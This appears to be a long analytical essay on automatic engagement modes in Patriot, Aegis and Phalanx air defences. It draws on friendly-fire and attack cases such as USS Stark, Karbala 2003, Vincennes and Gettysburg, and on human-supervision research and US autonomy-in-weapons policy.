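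Clemente said that Ukraine used some of its Patriots to protect fixed sites and moved others, mounted on trucks that Germany had donated, close to the front to attack aircraft at the edge of the missile's range. She also described earlier ambushes of Russian Su-27 fighters along the border. TWZ links these ambushes to a series of Russian aircraft losses over Russian territory in May 2023.

The published distances are hard to reconcile. Kyiv Post gives Patriot a range of 160 km, and the Modern War Institute puts the A-50 more than 160 km from the front line. If both figures are right, the battery must have fired from the front line or beyond it, which TWZ thought unlikely. Either the missile flies further than the published figure or the aircraft was closer. Clemente is still the best public source on which weapon was used, since her command helped prepare Ukrainian crews and she had no obvious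 reason to invent the story.

Russia used its A-50s to spot Ukrainian aircraft and, according to Ukrainian officials, to direct missile and drone strikes, so shooting one down protected Ukrainian cities. A country under attack can reasonably call these ambushes defensive, but that sense of the word is much broader than the limit that made automatic firing acceptable. The A-50 was not approaching anything that the battery protected, and the crew had far more time than an operator needs to approve a shot. Even at an average of 1,000 metres per second, an interceptor would need 160 seconds to cover 160 km.

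Nothing in these accounts suggests that the batteries fired automatically. People must choose the place and moment of an ambush, and almost certainly the target. The ambushes show that Patriot's hardware does not limit it to defence, but they don't show whether its automatic mode would also fire at a target flying away.

They do show how easily the limits can be changed. The Ukrainians changed the geographic limit by driving the trucks forward. German officials changed it too, by approving Patriot shots at aircraft in Russian airspace, although the use of German-supplied weapons inside Russia had earlier caused friction between Berlin and Kyiv. Neither change required new equipment or software.

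Automatic fire at a class of target that was tested around an air base in the rear may be unsafe 100 km further forward, where friendly jets, drones and helicopters cross the front at low level with their IFF switched off. Permission for a mobile system to fire automatically should therefore specify the place as well as the target, and should lapse whenever the battery moves.

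## Deciding who switches it on and off

Someone has to give that permission, usually before any target appears. An operator who approves a single shot can see the track, but a commander who selects an automatic engagement mode approves every shot the system will take until somebody switches it off. Those shots may include some at aircraft and missiles that were still on the ground when the commander selected the mode, so the commander has to judge in advance everything the radar might pick up while the mode is on.

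The length of that time matters as much as the list of targets. The earlier illustration from the 2003 Iraq war used two million observations of friendly aircraft in 30 days and one wrongful shot per million observations. If every battery had stayed in automatic mode throughout, the coalition could have expected two wrongful shots. If the batteries had instead switched to automatic for ten minutes around each of the nine Iraqi missiles, they would have spent 90 of the 43,200 minutes in that mode, and the expected number would have fallen to about 0.004. Even with twenty false alarms for every real missile, it would have been only 0.09.

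Switching to automatic firing for short periods works only if the warning comes in time and from a source other than the track the system will fire at, such as a satellite's report of a missile launch. If the crew relies on a suspicious track on the battery's own screen, a false track could prompt them to switch to automatic, and the system could then fire at it.

Someone with authority to switch on the automatic mode has to be present when the warning comes. A ship's captain cannot sit at a console all day, so an officer on watch needs authority to switch it on for warnings that the captain has described beforehand. That authority should lapse after a fixed time or when the watch changes, whichever comes first, so that nobody inherits a setting without knowing it. These arrangements were missing in two cases. In one, the crew left a gun off, and in the other, an officer released a missile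 by accident.

### USS Stark

On the evening of 17 May 1987 the frigate USS Stark was patrolling the central Persian Gulf, outside the war zones that Iran and Iraq had declared. An Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at it. Both hit, 20 to 30 seconds apart, and killed 37 sailors. The crew never fired a weapon or launched a decoy.

Accounts of the Stark's Phalanx differ. The Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* reported that the captain, Glenn Brindel, said the crew normally kept it in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. The newspaper's *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark’s Failure to Detect Missile* also reported his statement that he had the gun in a manual mode.

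The formal investigation, which Rear Admiral Grant Sharp completed in June 1987 and the U.S. Navy (2018) released under the Freedom of Information Act, found that the gun was in stand-by throughout the attack and that nobody switched it even to manual. Brindel's reason explains why a crew would choose manual over automatic, but not why it would leave the gun in stand-by, because a gun in manual mode also waits for an order.

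The gun's operator had gone to the toilet at about 20:50. A senior technician had let him go, but nobody told the tactical action officer, the lieutenant in charge of the ship's defence during that watch. At 21:04 the technician sent someone to fetch the operator. His post was still empty when the missiles arrived.

The investigation and the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* together give this sequence, with distances in nautical miles:

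| Time | Distance to the Mirage | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 20:58 | 70 | The Stark's radar picks up the aircraft |
| 21:03 | 43 | A radar operator asks to send a standard radio warning, and the lieutenant tells him to wait |
| 21:05 | 32.5 | The Mirage turns towards the ship, and nobody notices |
| 21:07 | 22.5 | The pilot fires the first Exocet, and the lieutenant notices the turn and sends for the captain |
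| 21:08 | About 12 | The crew sends two radio warnings, and the pilot fires the second Exocet |
| 21:09 | About 10 | Both missiles hit |

An Exocet had a nominal range of 38 miles. The Mirage closed from 43 miles to 32.5 in two minutes, so it came within that range at about 21:04, five minutes before the first hit. A standing order to turn the ship and put the Phalanx in automatic whenever an Iraqi aircraft on an attack course came that close would have given the crew those five minutes. The destroyer USS Coontz had done something similar three days earlier. When a Mirage came within 39 miles, the destroyer's crew asked the pilot to identify himself, turned the ship broadside, readied a missile and armed the decoy launchers.

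Such an order would not have kept the gun in automatic for long. Iraqi aircraft had flown about 330 of these missions in the previous nine months, or 1.2 a day. Even if every one had come within range of the same ship, ten minutes in automatic for each would have added up to 12 minutes a day, less than 1 per cent of the time. Brindel's fear of hitting a harmless aircraft was a reasonable objection to leaving the gun in automatic all day, but a much weaker objection to ten minutes in automatic while an armed jet approached.

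It is less certain that the gun would have saved the ship. The U.S. Naval Institute thought it might have stopped both missiles if the crew had put it in automatic and turned the ship broadside. The missiles came from 30 degrees to the left of the bow, near the edge of the gun's blind sector, and the Stark held a steady course. A badly connected wire also sometimes made the gun fail one of its tests. The crew had last fired it on 22 March, eight weeks before the attack, and its calibration was overdue. However, Brindel's weapons staff had told him that it would work in an emergency setting, and the Institute found no evidence that it was out of action.

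The crew had the authority to act. The rules of engagement required captains to take all possible measures to protect their ships, and stated, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." The lieutenant was qualified to fight the ship in the captain's absence. The executive officer, the ship's second in command, had written authority to direct him in an emergency and was in the room for the last five minutes. He had come on routine business and did not ask what was happening. When an ensign finally went to operate the weapons console, the ensign had to ask the executive officer to get up from the chair.

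Brindel was in his cabin. He knew an Iraqi aircraft was heading south, but nobody told him when the ship's own radar picked it up. He also believed the ship was at readiness state Yellow, while the lieutenant and the ensign believed it was at White, a lower state.

The U.S. Naval Institute argues that "authority, however, does not equal expectation." The ship's briefings had warned of an indiscriminate attack, but the US naval command in the region worried most about mines and political incidents. Iraq was close to being an ally, so hastily shooting down one of its aircraft seemed the mistake to avoid. Under a general right of self-defence, the lieutenant had to decide, alone and late, whether this flight differed from the hundreds before it. An order that specified a distance would have spared him that decision. The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reported that the Navy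 later reprimanded Brindel and the weapons officer, and that both left the service.

### The F/A-18 near Karbala

The standby order that followed the loss of the Tornado in March 2003 was meant to give commanders a second look before any launch. It left the Patriot batteries in automatic mode, but their launchers could not fire until someone switched them to "ready".

On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. A Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile to its headquarters, the Information and Coordination Central, which also marked it as a missile. Seconds later a battery closer to the front reported a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) quotes US Central Command as saying in its summary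 of the inquiry that the matching reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

The tactical director, the officer in charge of engagements at the headquarters, then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted the crews to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. According to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), two interceptors hit one of the F/A-18s and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who was 30.

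The Washington Post reports that the headquarters ordered the launch of two missiles, which would make the shot deliberate. But according to the summary quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the headquarters "ordered the targeted battery to launch status". An order about the launchers' status fits Hawley's account, and a journalist could easily read it as an order to fire. Scharre's CNAS report also describes an accidental launch, but it draws on correspondence with Hawley, so it adds little independent support.

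The sources also disagree about what the track was. Central Command says the crews mistook the jet for a missile. Hawley says that radar interference had created the track and no missile was there, so the interceptor homed in on the jet instead. MIT Technology Review reports a similar theory from Theodore Postol, a weapons expert at MIT, that Patriot batteries in Iraq stood so close together that one could pick up another's radar signals and show a target that did not exist. A witness whose account is in the AI Incident Database saw such false missiles on the screens of a Patriot command post, and watched a technician from the manufacturer run in shouting "Don't shoot!"

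If interference was the cause, the agreement between the two batteries was very weak evidence of a real missile. Suppose each battery shows a false missile in one alert out of a thousand. If the causes are unrelated, both will do so in only one alert out of a million. If the same interference reaches both, a false missile on one will almost always appear on the other, so the chance of both showing one stays close to one in a thousand.

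### Why the second look failed

The launchers' status and the engagement mode were separate settings, and the effect of changing one depended on the other:

| | Launchers on standby | Launchers at ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | Nothing can launch | The system fires if an operator approves |
| Automatic mode | Nothing can launch | The system fires at any track that meets its criteria |

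Moving the launchers to ready is only preparation in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it permits them to fire. The director gave an order that would have been harmless in semi-automatic mode, but the batteries were in automatic. Hawley thinks the director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. The director could not have noticed the mode from the launchers' behaviour, because on standby they behave the same way in both modes.

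The commanders who ordered the standby had also left crews no way to get ready without firing. They could have told crews to switch to semi-automatic before bringing up the launchers, though an operator would then have needed seconds to approve a shot. The Congressional Research Service reports that a Patriot launcher can be ready in under nine seconds, so the head start the director wanted would probably have saved no more than that.

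Clearer orders, such as "Prepare, but do not fire" or "You may fire at this track," would also have helped, because they cannot be confused the way "ready" can. Requiring the battery to report its current mode to headquarters before obeying would have exposed the mistake too. The Army's later Weapon Safe feature uses the equipment to remove the ambiguity, since an operator has to consent to the engagement itself.

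Even so, a correct second look might not have saved White. Two batteries and a headquarters believed they were watching a missile, and a director who understood the settings could well have approved the shot. Looking again at the same radar picture gives a person time to reconsider but no new information, and someone needed to know that two US Navy jets were flying home through that airspace.

### Stopping a shot

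The Aegis firing switch and the Patriot standby setting both work before launch. After launch, a crew can only order a halt or abort the missile in flight, and the orders are easy to confuse. In US air defence usage, "hold fire" is an emergency order to stop firing and, where possible, destroy missiles already in the air. "Cease fire" stops new launches but lets those missiles continue. "Weapons hold" forbids crews to start an engagement except in self-defence or on a formal order, but does not order them to stop one already under way. It would not have forbidden the shot at the Tornado, which the crew fired in self-defence.

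An Army board of inquiry thought that the tactical director should have aborted the interceptors that killed White, because enough evidence was available after the launch. It recommended a formal reprimand from a general. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do and never knew for certain that they had engaged a friendly aircraft. The short time available supports his view. At an average of 1,000 metres per second, an interceptor reaches a target 20 km away in 20 seconds. The director would have had that long to notice that the launch was unintended, or that the track was false, and send an abort order to the battery. A Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post that nobody would face disciplinary action, so the board's recommendation was apparently not followed.

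The crew of USS Gettysburg had a similar problem in December 2024. According to Seck, the ship fired at two of its carrier's F/A-18s between 11:25 and 11:26 at night, and targeted a third without firing. An order to stop could have prevented the second launch only if someone had recognised the mistake almost at once. The investigators found that the captain had little situational awareness. Task & Purpose reports that they also said physical and psychological factors may have made it harder for the sailors on watch to understand events.

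More people should therefore have the power to stop a shot than to start one. Any operator who sees a reason to doubt a track should be able to halt its engagement without asking. But the decision to switch off the whole automatic mode belongs to the officer in charge, because doing so during a saturation attack would leave the ship relying on manual approval when its crew is busiest.

### Moving the decision to the Air Force

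In wartime, Army Patriot units work under the operational control of the Air Force. After White's death the Air Force withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless its controller specifically approved the shot. Central Command found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), but the Air Force's change removed the permission that crew had relied on.

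Hawley writes that this took Patriot "out of the fight", because there is often too little time to ask for approval before a ballistic missile lands. On the assumptions used earlier, a crew told of the launch immediately has 110 seconds to decide on a single shot for the shortest flight in the student slides on MIT OpenCourseWare (2004). Identifying the threat can take up to 60 seconds, which would leave 50 for the controller to receive the request, consider it and reply.

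If the crew hears of the launch halfway through the flight, it has only 20 seconds in all and would probably miss its chance to fire if it asked first. A six-minute flight with immediate warning would leave 230 seconds for the same exchange. So Hawley's claim holds for short flights and late warnings, but it is too broad for longer flights, provided the communications work.

In return for the delay, the Air Force could offer better information about friendly planes. Its radar aircraft were tracking them, and in theory their crews could have told the Patriot batteries to hold fire, according to MIT Technology Review. In practice the batteries had little or no contact with those crews. A controller with access to the tracking information would have checked targets much better than the tactical director at the Patriot headquarters. The change also reassured pilots, some of whom had come to see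 Patriot as a threat. After an F-16 attacked a Patriot radar, another F-16 pilot called it "one radar they can't target us with any more," Trench Art reports.

A battery that needs approval from above cannot fire when its link fails, whatever is coming towards it. The battery that shot down the Tornado had only a voice relay through its neighbour. Under the new rule, its crew would have spared the Tornado, but they might also have had to let a real ballistic missile land while they waited for an answer.

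The restriction was never tested in the 2003 campaign, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot could have engaged, and the batteries launched nothing further. Hawley calls this luck. The restriction probably neither saved nor lost any lives after 2 April, so the outcome is little help in judging it. Patriot's two mistakes killed three airmen, while in February 1991 a single Iraqi Scud killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. If having to ask permission had let one such missile through, it would have killed far more people than both mistakes together.

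That comparison favours central control when there are many friendly aircraft and few missiles, and local authority when a barrage is expected. The Air Force could also divide the authority by target. It could keep every decision about aircraft and supposed anti-radiation missiles, because batteries are more prone to mistakes with those targets, and let batteries fire at ballistic missiles for a short period after an independent launch warning. Requiring an operator to approve each of those shots would have prevented the accidental launch in April 2003, without the delay of asking a distant headquarters.

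Hawley gave the latest public description of the arrangement in January 2017, writing that similar restrictions were still in place and that the Air Force retained engagement authority for any Patriot shot. Air Force doctrine provides for delegating air defence authority, so commanders may since have passed some of it down for particular wars or threats, but their orders are not public. When three US F-15E fighters were lost over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, early suspicion fell on ground-based defences. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that a Kuwaiti fighter responding to Iranian drones probably shot them down, so the loss does not show that the arrangement failed.

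## Keeping a supervisor who can intervene

Once an officer has switched on an automatic mode, the crew watching it is the main remaining protection against a wrong shot. To stop one, a crew member must be paying attention when the track appears, realise that the computer's label is wrong, and act before the interceptor reaches its target. Someone who manages each step four times out of five will stop only about half of the wrong shots, since 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.51.

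US policy has long required "positive human control" over systems such as Patriot. Hawley complained in 2017 that nobody had clearly defined the phrase. In his experience, officials declared the requirement met even when there was little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

### What Patriot crews could and could not do

Hawley's 1992 paper applied existing research on automation to air defence. He wrote it after several conversations in which he urged Patriot's developers and trainers, without success, to be cautious about the automatic mode. In 2004 he gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry into the previous year's losses. A technical specialist on the inquiry team then told Hawley that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq.

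The evidence for that remark is Hawley's own memory, and the original paper was never public. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) published a version only after the accidents. However, his research note *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (1994) shows that he was working on the problem for the Army nine years before the accidents. He doesn't claim to have foreseen when Patriot would fail. He thinks specialists like him can predict the kinds of error people will make with a machine, but not how many there will be or when.

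In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent that summer and autumn reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people who knew the system and watching crews train.

The team told Vane that people are bad at watching for a rare event over many hours. Automation makes the job harder in one respect, by giving operators less to do but more equipment to monitor. Operators also learn to stop checking after long periods without a failure. Patriot's two wrongful shots in 2003 involved only a few of the roughly 60 batteries in the field. Nearly every other crew could have trusted the computer completely for the whole campaign without causing an accident.

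Operators who only watch also lose practice. When something goes wrong, they take longer to notice it and to take over. Simulators help, but trainers find it hard to reproduce the extreme situations in which a person most needs to step in.

The Army made these problems worse after the 1991 war by reducing its crews' experience and training. It often put inexperienced people in key positions at the battery and at battalion headquarters, and its normal rotation of staff moved them on before they became proficient. The Army's board of inquiry criticised training built on "rote drills" and judged the system too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an undertrained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever mode it is in. The loss of the Tornado supports him, since a person probably approved that shot.

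In a 2007 report, Hawley traces the failure to Patriot's design. Engineers automated what they could and left the rest to the operators, without finding out whether people could do it. The developers knew that the computer sometimes mislabelled tracks and assumed that operators would compensate, but nobody tested that assumption.

The tests that followed the war had the same weakness. Before the 2006 trial of new Patriot software, the test unit completed its training but missed its performance goals. The Army Evaluation Center concluded that operators needed more preparation for the software than the Army's training standard provided. The request to release the software largely left out these problems. The testers regarded operators' performance as secondary and relied mainly on questionnaires. Hawley objects that operators new to a function often don't know what they are missing, so they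 can't report it.

Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) argued in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* that crews of more complex systems need more hours of practice and different training, so that they understand how the system reaches its conclusions. The Army also tried moving the firing decision from two people in a van to a larger team at the battalion command post, similar to the one on an Aegis ship. More people can catch more mistakes but take longer to agree. By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, but it had not substantially lengthened crew training.

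A general commissioned this investigation to explain two accidents. It had no comparison group of better-trained crews, so it can't show how many wrong shots better training would have prevented.

### Experiments on people watching machines

In 1993 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published two experiments with 40 participants in all. Most of them steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel over four 30-minute sessions, while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others.

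After about 20 minutes, participants with steady automation caught far fewer of its failures than participants whose automation kept changing. But participants whose only task was to watch the gauges caught the failures very efficiently. A commander can apply that result by having one operator only check the computer's labels, with no other duties such as answering the radio.

Parasuraman and two colleagues tried another remedy in 1996. Midway through an experiment, they handed the gauges back to the participants for ten minutes, then returned the task to the machine. Afterwards the participants caught significantly more of its failures. In *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, Parasuraman and Barnes considered shifting tasks between person and machine for military use. An air defence crew could do something similar by identifying tracks manually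 for part of each quiet watch.

In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft, some with a computer aid that pointed out problems and recommended actions. The other instruments were always right, and the students knew it. When the aid failed to mention a problem, students who had it responded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When it recommended something the instruments contradicted, they followed it about two times in three.

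The simulator study tested students, not missile crews, but Mosier, Skitka and others had earlier found the same kinds of error among professional airline pilots. Experience alone therefore doesn't remove them.

Mary Cummings studied a task closer to naval work, using a simulation in which people supervised Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. Her team sent them questions through an instant-messaging window to measure how well they were keeping up. *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* reports that some participants became absorbed in the messages and neglected the missiles. The Tomahawk attacks targets on land, so the time pressure differs from that in air defence, but warship crews also handle constant messages.

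Knowing a little about AI may be worse than knowing nothing. In a 2024 study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, so the results are only suggestive of what a short military course would do.

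### USS Vincennes

The crew of the Vincennes misread data that Aegis displayed correctly and shot down Iran Air Flight 655 with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The captain gave permission to fire and the crew launched the missiles, so automatic firing played no part.

The airliner was climbing through a commercial air route and sending a civilian IFF code. A crew member reported a military code that the ship associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. Navy investigators thought he had probably left his IFF equipment's range setting on the airfield, so that it picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Another sailor then made the false report of a descent, while the recorded data showed the aircraft climbing through about 12,000 feet (3,700 metres). The investigators called this "scenario fulfilment", meaning that the crew expected an attack and unconsciously fitted what they saw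 to that expectation.

One officer did tell the captain that the aircraft might be a commercial flight. The crew of the nearby frigate USS Sides tracked the same aircraft, and their captain decided that it was not a threat.

The Vincennes shootdown is the best evidence that keeping a person in the loop does not guarantee a correct decision, but it is weaker evidence for automatic firing. An Aegis doctrine statement limited to fast objects just above the sea would never have matched an airliner at 12,000 feet. A statement covering any unidentified aircraft approaching from Iran probably would have matched it, and the system would have shot it down without anyone misreading a screen.

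The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed the system's wrong label, while the Vincennes crew overlooked correct data, so telling operators to trust the machine less would have helped only the Patriot crew. Both crews needed someone to check the claim that led them to fire against a separate source, such as the altitude reading or the flight schedule.

The US Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. Its researchers trained whole teams to pass on information before anyone asked for it. They also designed a display that listed the evidence for and against each possible identity of a track, so that an officer who suspected an F-14 would also see the reasons to doubt it. Patriot's developers seem not to have learned from the Vincennes. Hawley found no mention of it in 20 years of Army documents on how soldiers worked with Patriot, although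 specialists had discussed the case widely.

### USS Gettysburg

People also decided whether to fire when the USS Gettysburg shot down its own carrier's F/A-18 in December 2024. The Navy has not said which Aegis setting the crew was using. But TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the investigation treats the shots as the captain's decision and blames him for it. Investigators called it "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). They also criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of information from the ship's equipment.

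That equipment had been failing for weeks. Seck reports that Link 16, the data network that shares the positions of friendly ships and aircraft, was down that evening from about six until just after nine. The Houthis responded to US air strikes sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some of the returning jets to defend the ships. Observers on the Gettysburg believed all the friendly aircraft had landed.

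The ship then reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The crew marked the two jets as unknown, and the ship eventually identified the one it hit as a Houthi cruise missile. The sailors on watch did not know that the ship's IFF was not showing some replies.

A missing IFF reply looks the same on the screen whether the aircraft sent none or the ship's receiver dropped it. Suppose one friendly aircraft in 100 normally fails to reply. If the receiver drops half the replies, about 50 in 100 friendly aircraft will seem silent, and a missing reply will be little evidence that an aircraft is hostile. A supervisor can't allow for this without knowing about the fault.

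Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote in February 2025 that several people could have stopped the shot. His essay, *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* (Station HYPO), relies on unnamed sources. In his account, one operator received a valid friendly reply from the jet before the helicopter landed. Another recognised the jet from its radar emissions, but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the message got stuck in the computer. Someone on the carrier said over the air defence circuit that the aircraft was friendly, but did not insist.

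Eyer also writes that the ship automatically queries a target's IFF before any missile launch and blocks the shot if it gets a valid reply. If so, a fault in the IFF equipment both disabled the automatic safeguard and misled the people who were supposed to back it up.

The Navy published its findings in December 2025 with heavy redactions, so Eyer's account of the individual operators remains unconfirmed. The official summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) supports his general picture. It blames too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for sailors speaking up firmly when they see a mistake, even a superior's.

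Commanders outside the ship also failed to intervene. Seck reports that the officer in charge of the carrier group's battle watch gave no order to halt for almost five minutes after someone on a voice circuit said "Stop shooting at us". The second missile had already missed by then, passing one or two plane-lengths behind its target. But if the crew had fired at the third jet they were targeting, nobody on the carrier would have told them to stop.

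A senior officer told TWZ that the IFF fault affected other ships, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident. The Navy also began 15 training initiatives. Software can fix the fault, but junior sailors need practice to interrupt a captain who is about to fire.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait during Iranian air attacks in March 2026, and all six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake. "Air defences" can include fighter aircraft, though many readers took it to mean a missile battery.

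The Wall Street Journal soon reported, citing three unnamed sources, that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and hit all three jets. Tyler Rogoway (2026), the editor of the defence news site TWZ, thought the damage and the survival of every crew member fitted smaller air-to-air missiles better than a large ground-launched one. An unverified video shows the F/A-18 close to one of the burning jets. *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (Newdick, 2026) quotes a former F/A-18 pilot who could imagine one accidental launch, but not three.

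In June the account of the lone F/A-18 was still uncorroborated (Binnie, 2026, *Iran conflict 2026*), but it remains the most likely explanation. If it is right, a pilot fired the shots, probably within sight of the targets. Nobody has explained why IFF, which both types of aircraft carry, didn't prevent them, as The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) points out.

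New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* nevertheless called a Kuwaiti Patriot the consensus culprit and used the case to warn about the battery's software. No public evidence shows that a Patriot fired, in any mode. The Iran war's latest friendly-fire loss also came from the air. On 4 December 2026 a US F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after what the military called "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft, according to Scripps News' *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz due to 'incorrect targeting'* (2026). The military has not published the circumstances, so that case is not yet evidence about automatic firing either.

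### Habits of distrust

In a 2016 CNAS report, Scharre contrasts the Aegis and Patriot communities to show that the organisation running an automated weapon matters as much as the technology. The habits he later saw at Dahlgren illustrate the difference.

The Gettysburg complicates that contrast:

| | Patriot crews, 2003 | Aegis crews, as Scharre describes them | USS Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
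| Practice | Rote drills, often with inexperienced operators | Months of writing and testing doctrine | With its carrier group for 7 of the previous 45 days |
| Knowledge of faults | Test results on mislabelled tracks did not reach operators | Crews look for unwanted matches with the firing key at red | The watch did not know that IFF was failing |
| Attitude to the computer | Trust without question | Automatic firing kept for raids | Too much reliance on the ship's data |

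By the night of the shooting, an Aegis ship had developed several of the weaknesses that Hawley found in Patriot units. Scharre visited a training centre and met some of the Navy's best instructors, while the Navy's investigators examined one ship on its worst night. Neither is a fair sample of the Aegis fleet, but together they suggest that good habits vary between crews and over time, so a commander can't assume a crew has them because of the system it operates.

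Hawley wants air defence units to work like what researchers call high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous operations with very few accidents because their members constantly expect something to go wrong. His examples are air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks. Flight decks still have accidents, though. The Harry S. Truman, the carrier the Gettysburg was escorting, lost two more F/A-18s when they went overboard in April and May 2025. The investigators cited poor communication in one case and inadequate maintenance and training in the other.

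### When the supervisor should leave the machine alone

Hawley rejects a ban on automatic firing, although his findings could support one on the grounds that no one can supervise such firing properly. He accepts it against a saturation attack, when operators who trust the computer too little are dangerous. Trusting it too much is also dangerous, but in quiet skies.

Letting a supervisor intervene becomes less worthwhile as the number of incoming missiles grows. For a rough calculation, suppose a supervisor stops half of the wrong shots but also one correct shot in 20. With the two wrong shots and nine missiles of the 2003 campaign, the supervisor would on average save one aircraft and let through 0.45 of a missile. With the same friendly traffic and 900 missiles, the supervisor would still save one aircraft but let through 45 missiles. If losing an aircraft is as bad as letting through one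 missile, intervening stops being worthwhile at about 20 missiles. A more expert crew would raise that number, because it would stop more wrong shots and fewer correct ones.

Hawley therefore attaches conditions to his acceptance. Users must assume that the system can be wrong and learn from its mistakes. Operators need long, hands-on practice with difficult cases. Developers must have expert operators test the division of work between people and machine on early prototypes, before the design is fixed. Crews with enough hands-on practice can also judge when a raid has become heavy enough for them to stop interfering.

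A commander can test a supervisor the same way as a target class. Instructors can insert false missiles and mislabelled friendly aircraft into a simulated watch, along with simulated attacks, and count how often the operator stops mistaken shots and how often he or she stops correct ones. Catching 30 planted errors out of 30 shows only that the operator's miss rate is below about one in ten, with 95 per cent confidence. The test should come late in a long watch, with the usual radio traffic and a fault or two in the equipment, because an operator who expects a trick will be far more alert than one who has seen nothing unusual for weeks.

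## Writing the limits into rules

For about thirty years, armed forces kept automatic defences within limits through orders, switch settings and training, with no public general rule. The Pentagon published the first such rule in November 2012 and issued the current version, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in January 2023. It applies only to US forces, so it does not bind Iron Dome's Israeli crews or foreign navies that use Phalanx.

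The directive calls a weapon system autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself once someone has switched it on, even if an operator can override it. Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot are therefore autonomous weapons whenever they are in an automatic engagement mode.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets an operator has selected. The operator may select a group, such as one flight of enemy aircraft, but not a general class. Aegis's Auto-Special setting is autonomous, even when an officer turns the key after seeing a particular track, because the active doctrine describes a class of tracks.

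Two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before it enters formal development. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman must approve it again before it enters service. They check, among other things, that the weapon can keep to the time and area its commander intended, that its design accounts for risks to bystanders, and that lawyers have reviewed it. Some defensive weapons are exempt from both rounds of approval.

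### The exception, clause by clause

The exception that fits the older defences covers "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons that engage "materiel targets" in "local defense", to intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks" on places or vehicles with people in them. A weapon must meet all of these conditions.

Operator supervision means that the operator can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The operator must be able to limit the damage, but need not be able to prevent the first wrong shot. A Phalanx operator who needs two seconds to stop a mistaken burst, during which the gun fires 150 rounds, could still meet this standard.

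Materiel means equipment, including ships and aircraft. The condition keeps a weapon from searching for people, but a crewed fighter or speedboat still counts as a materiel target.

The directive does not define "local", "time-critical" or "saturation". A commander can define the last two by calculating decision time as described earlier, but the directive does not require anyone to do so. A programme office could therefore call an attack time-critical because it is fast, even if early warning leaves the crew a minute to decide.

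The last condition is that the weapon must protect an installation with personnel, or a ship, aircraft or vehicle with people aboard. This ties the exception to saving lives, which is the strongest reason for not waiting for a person's approval.

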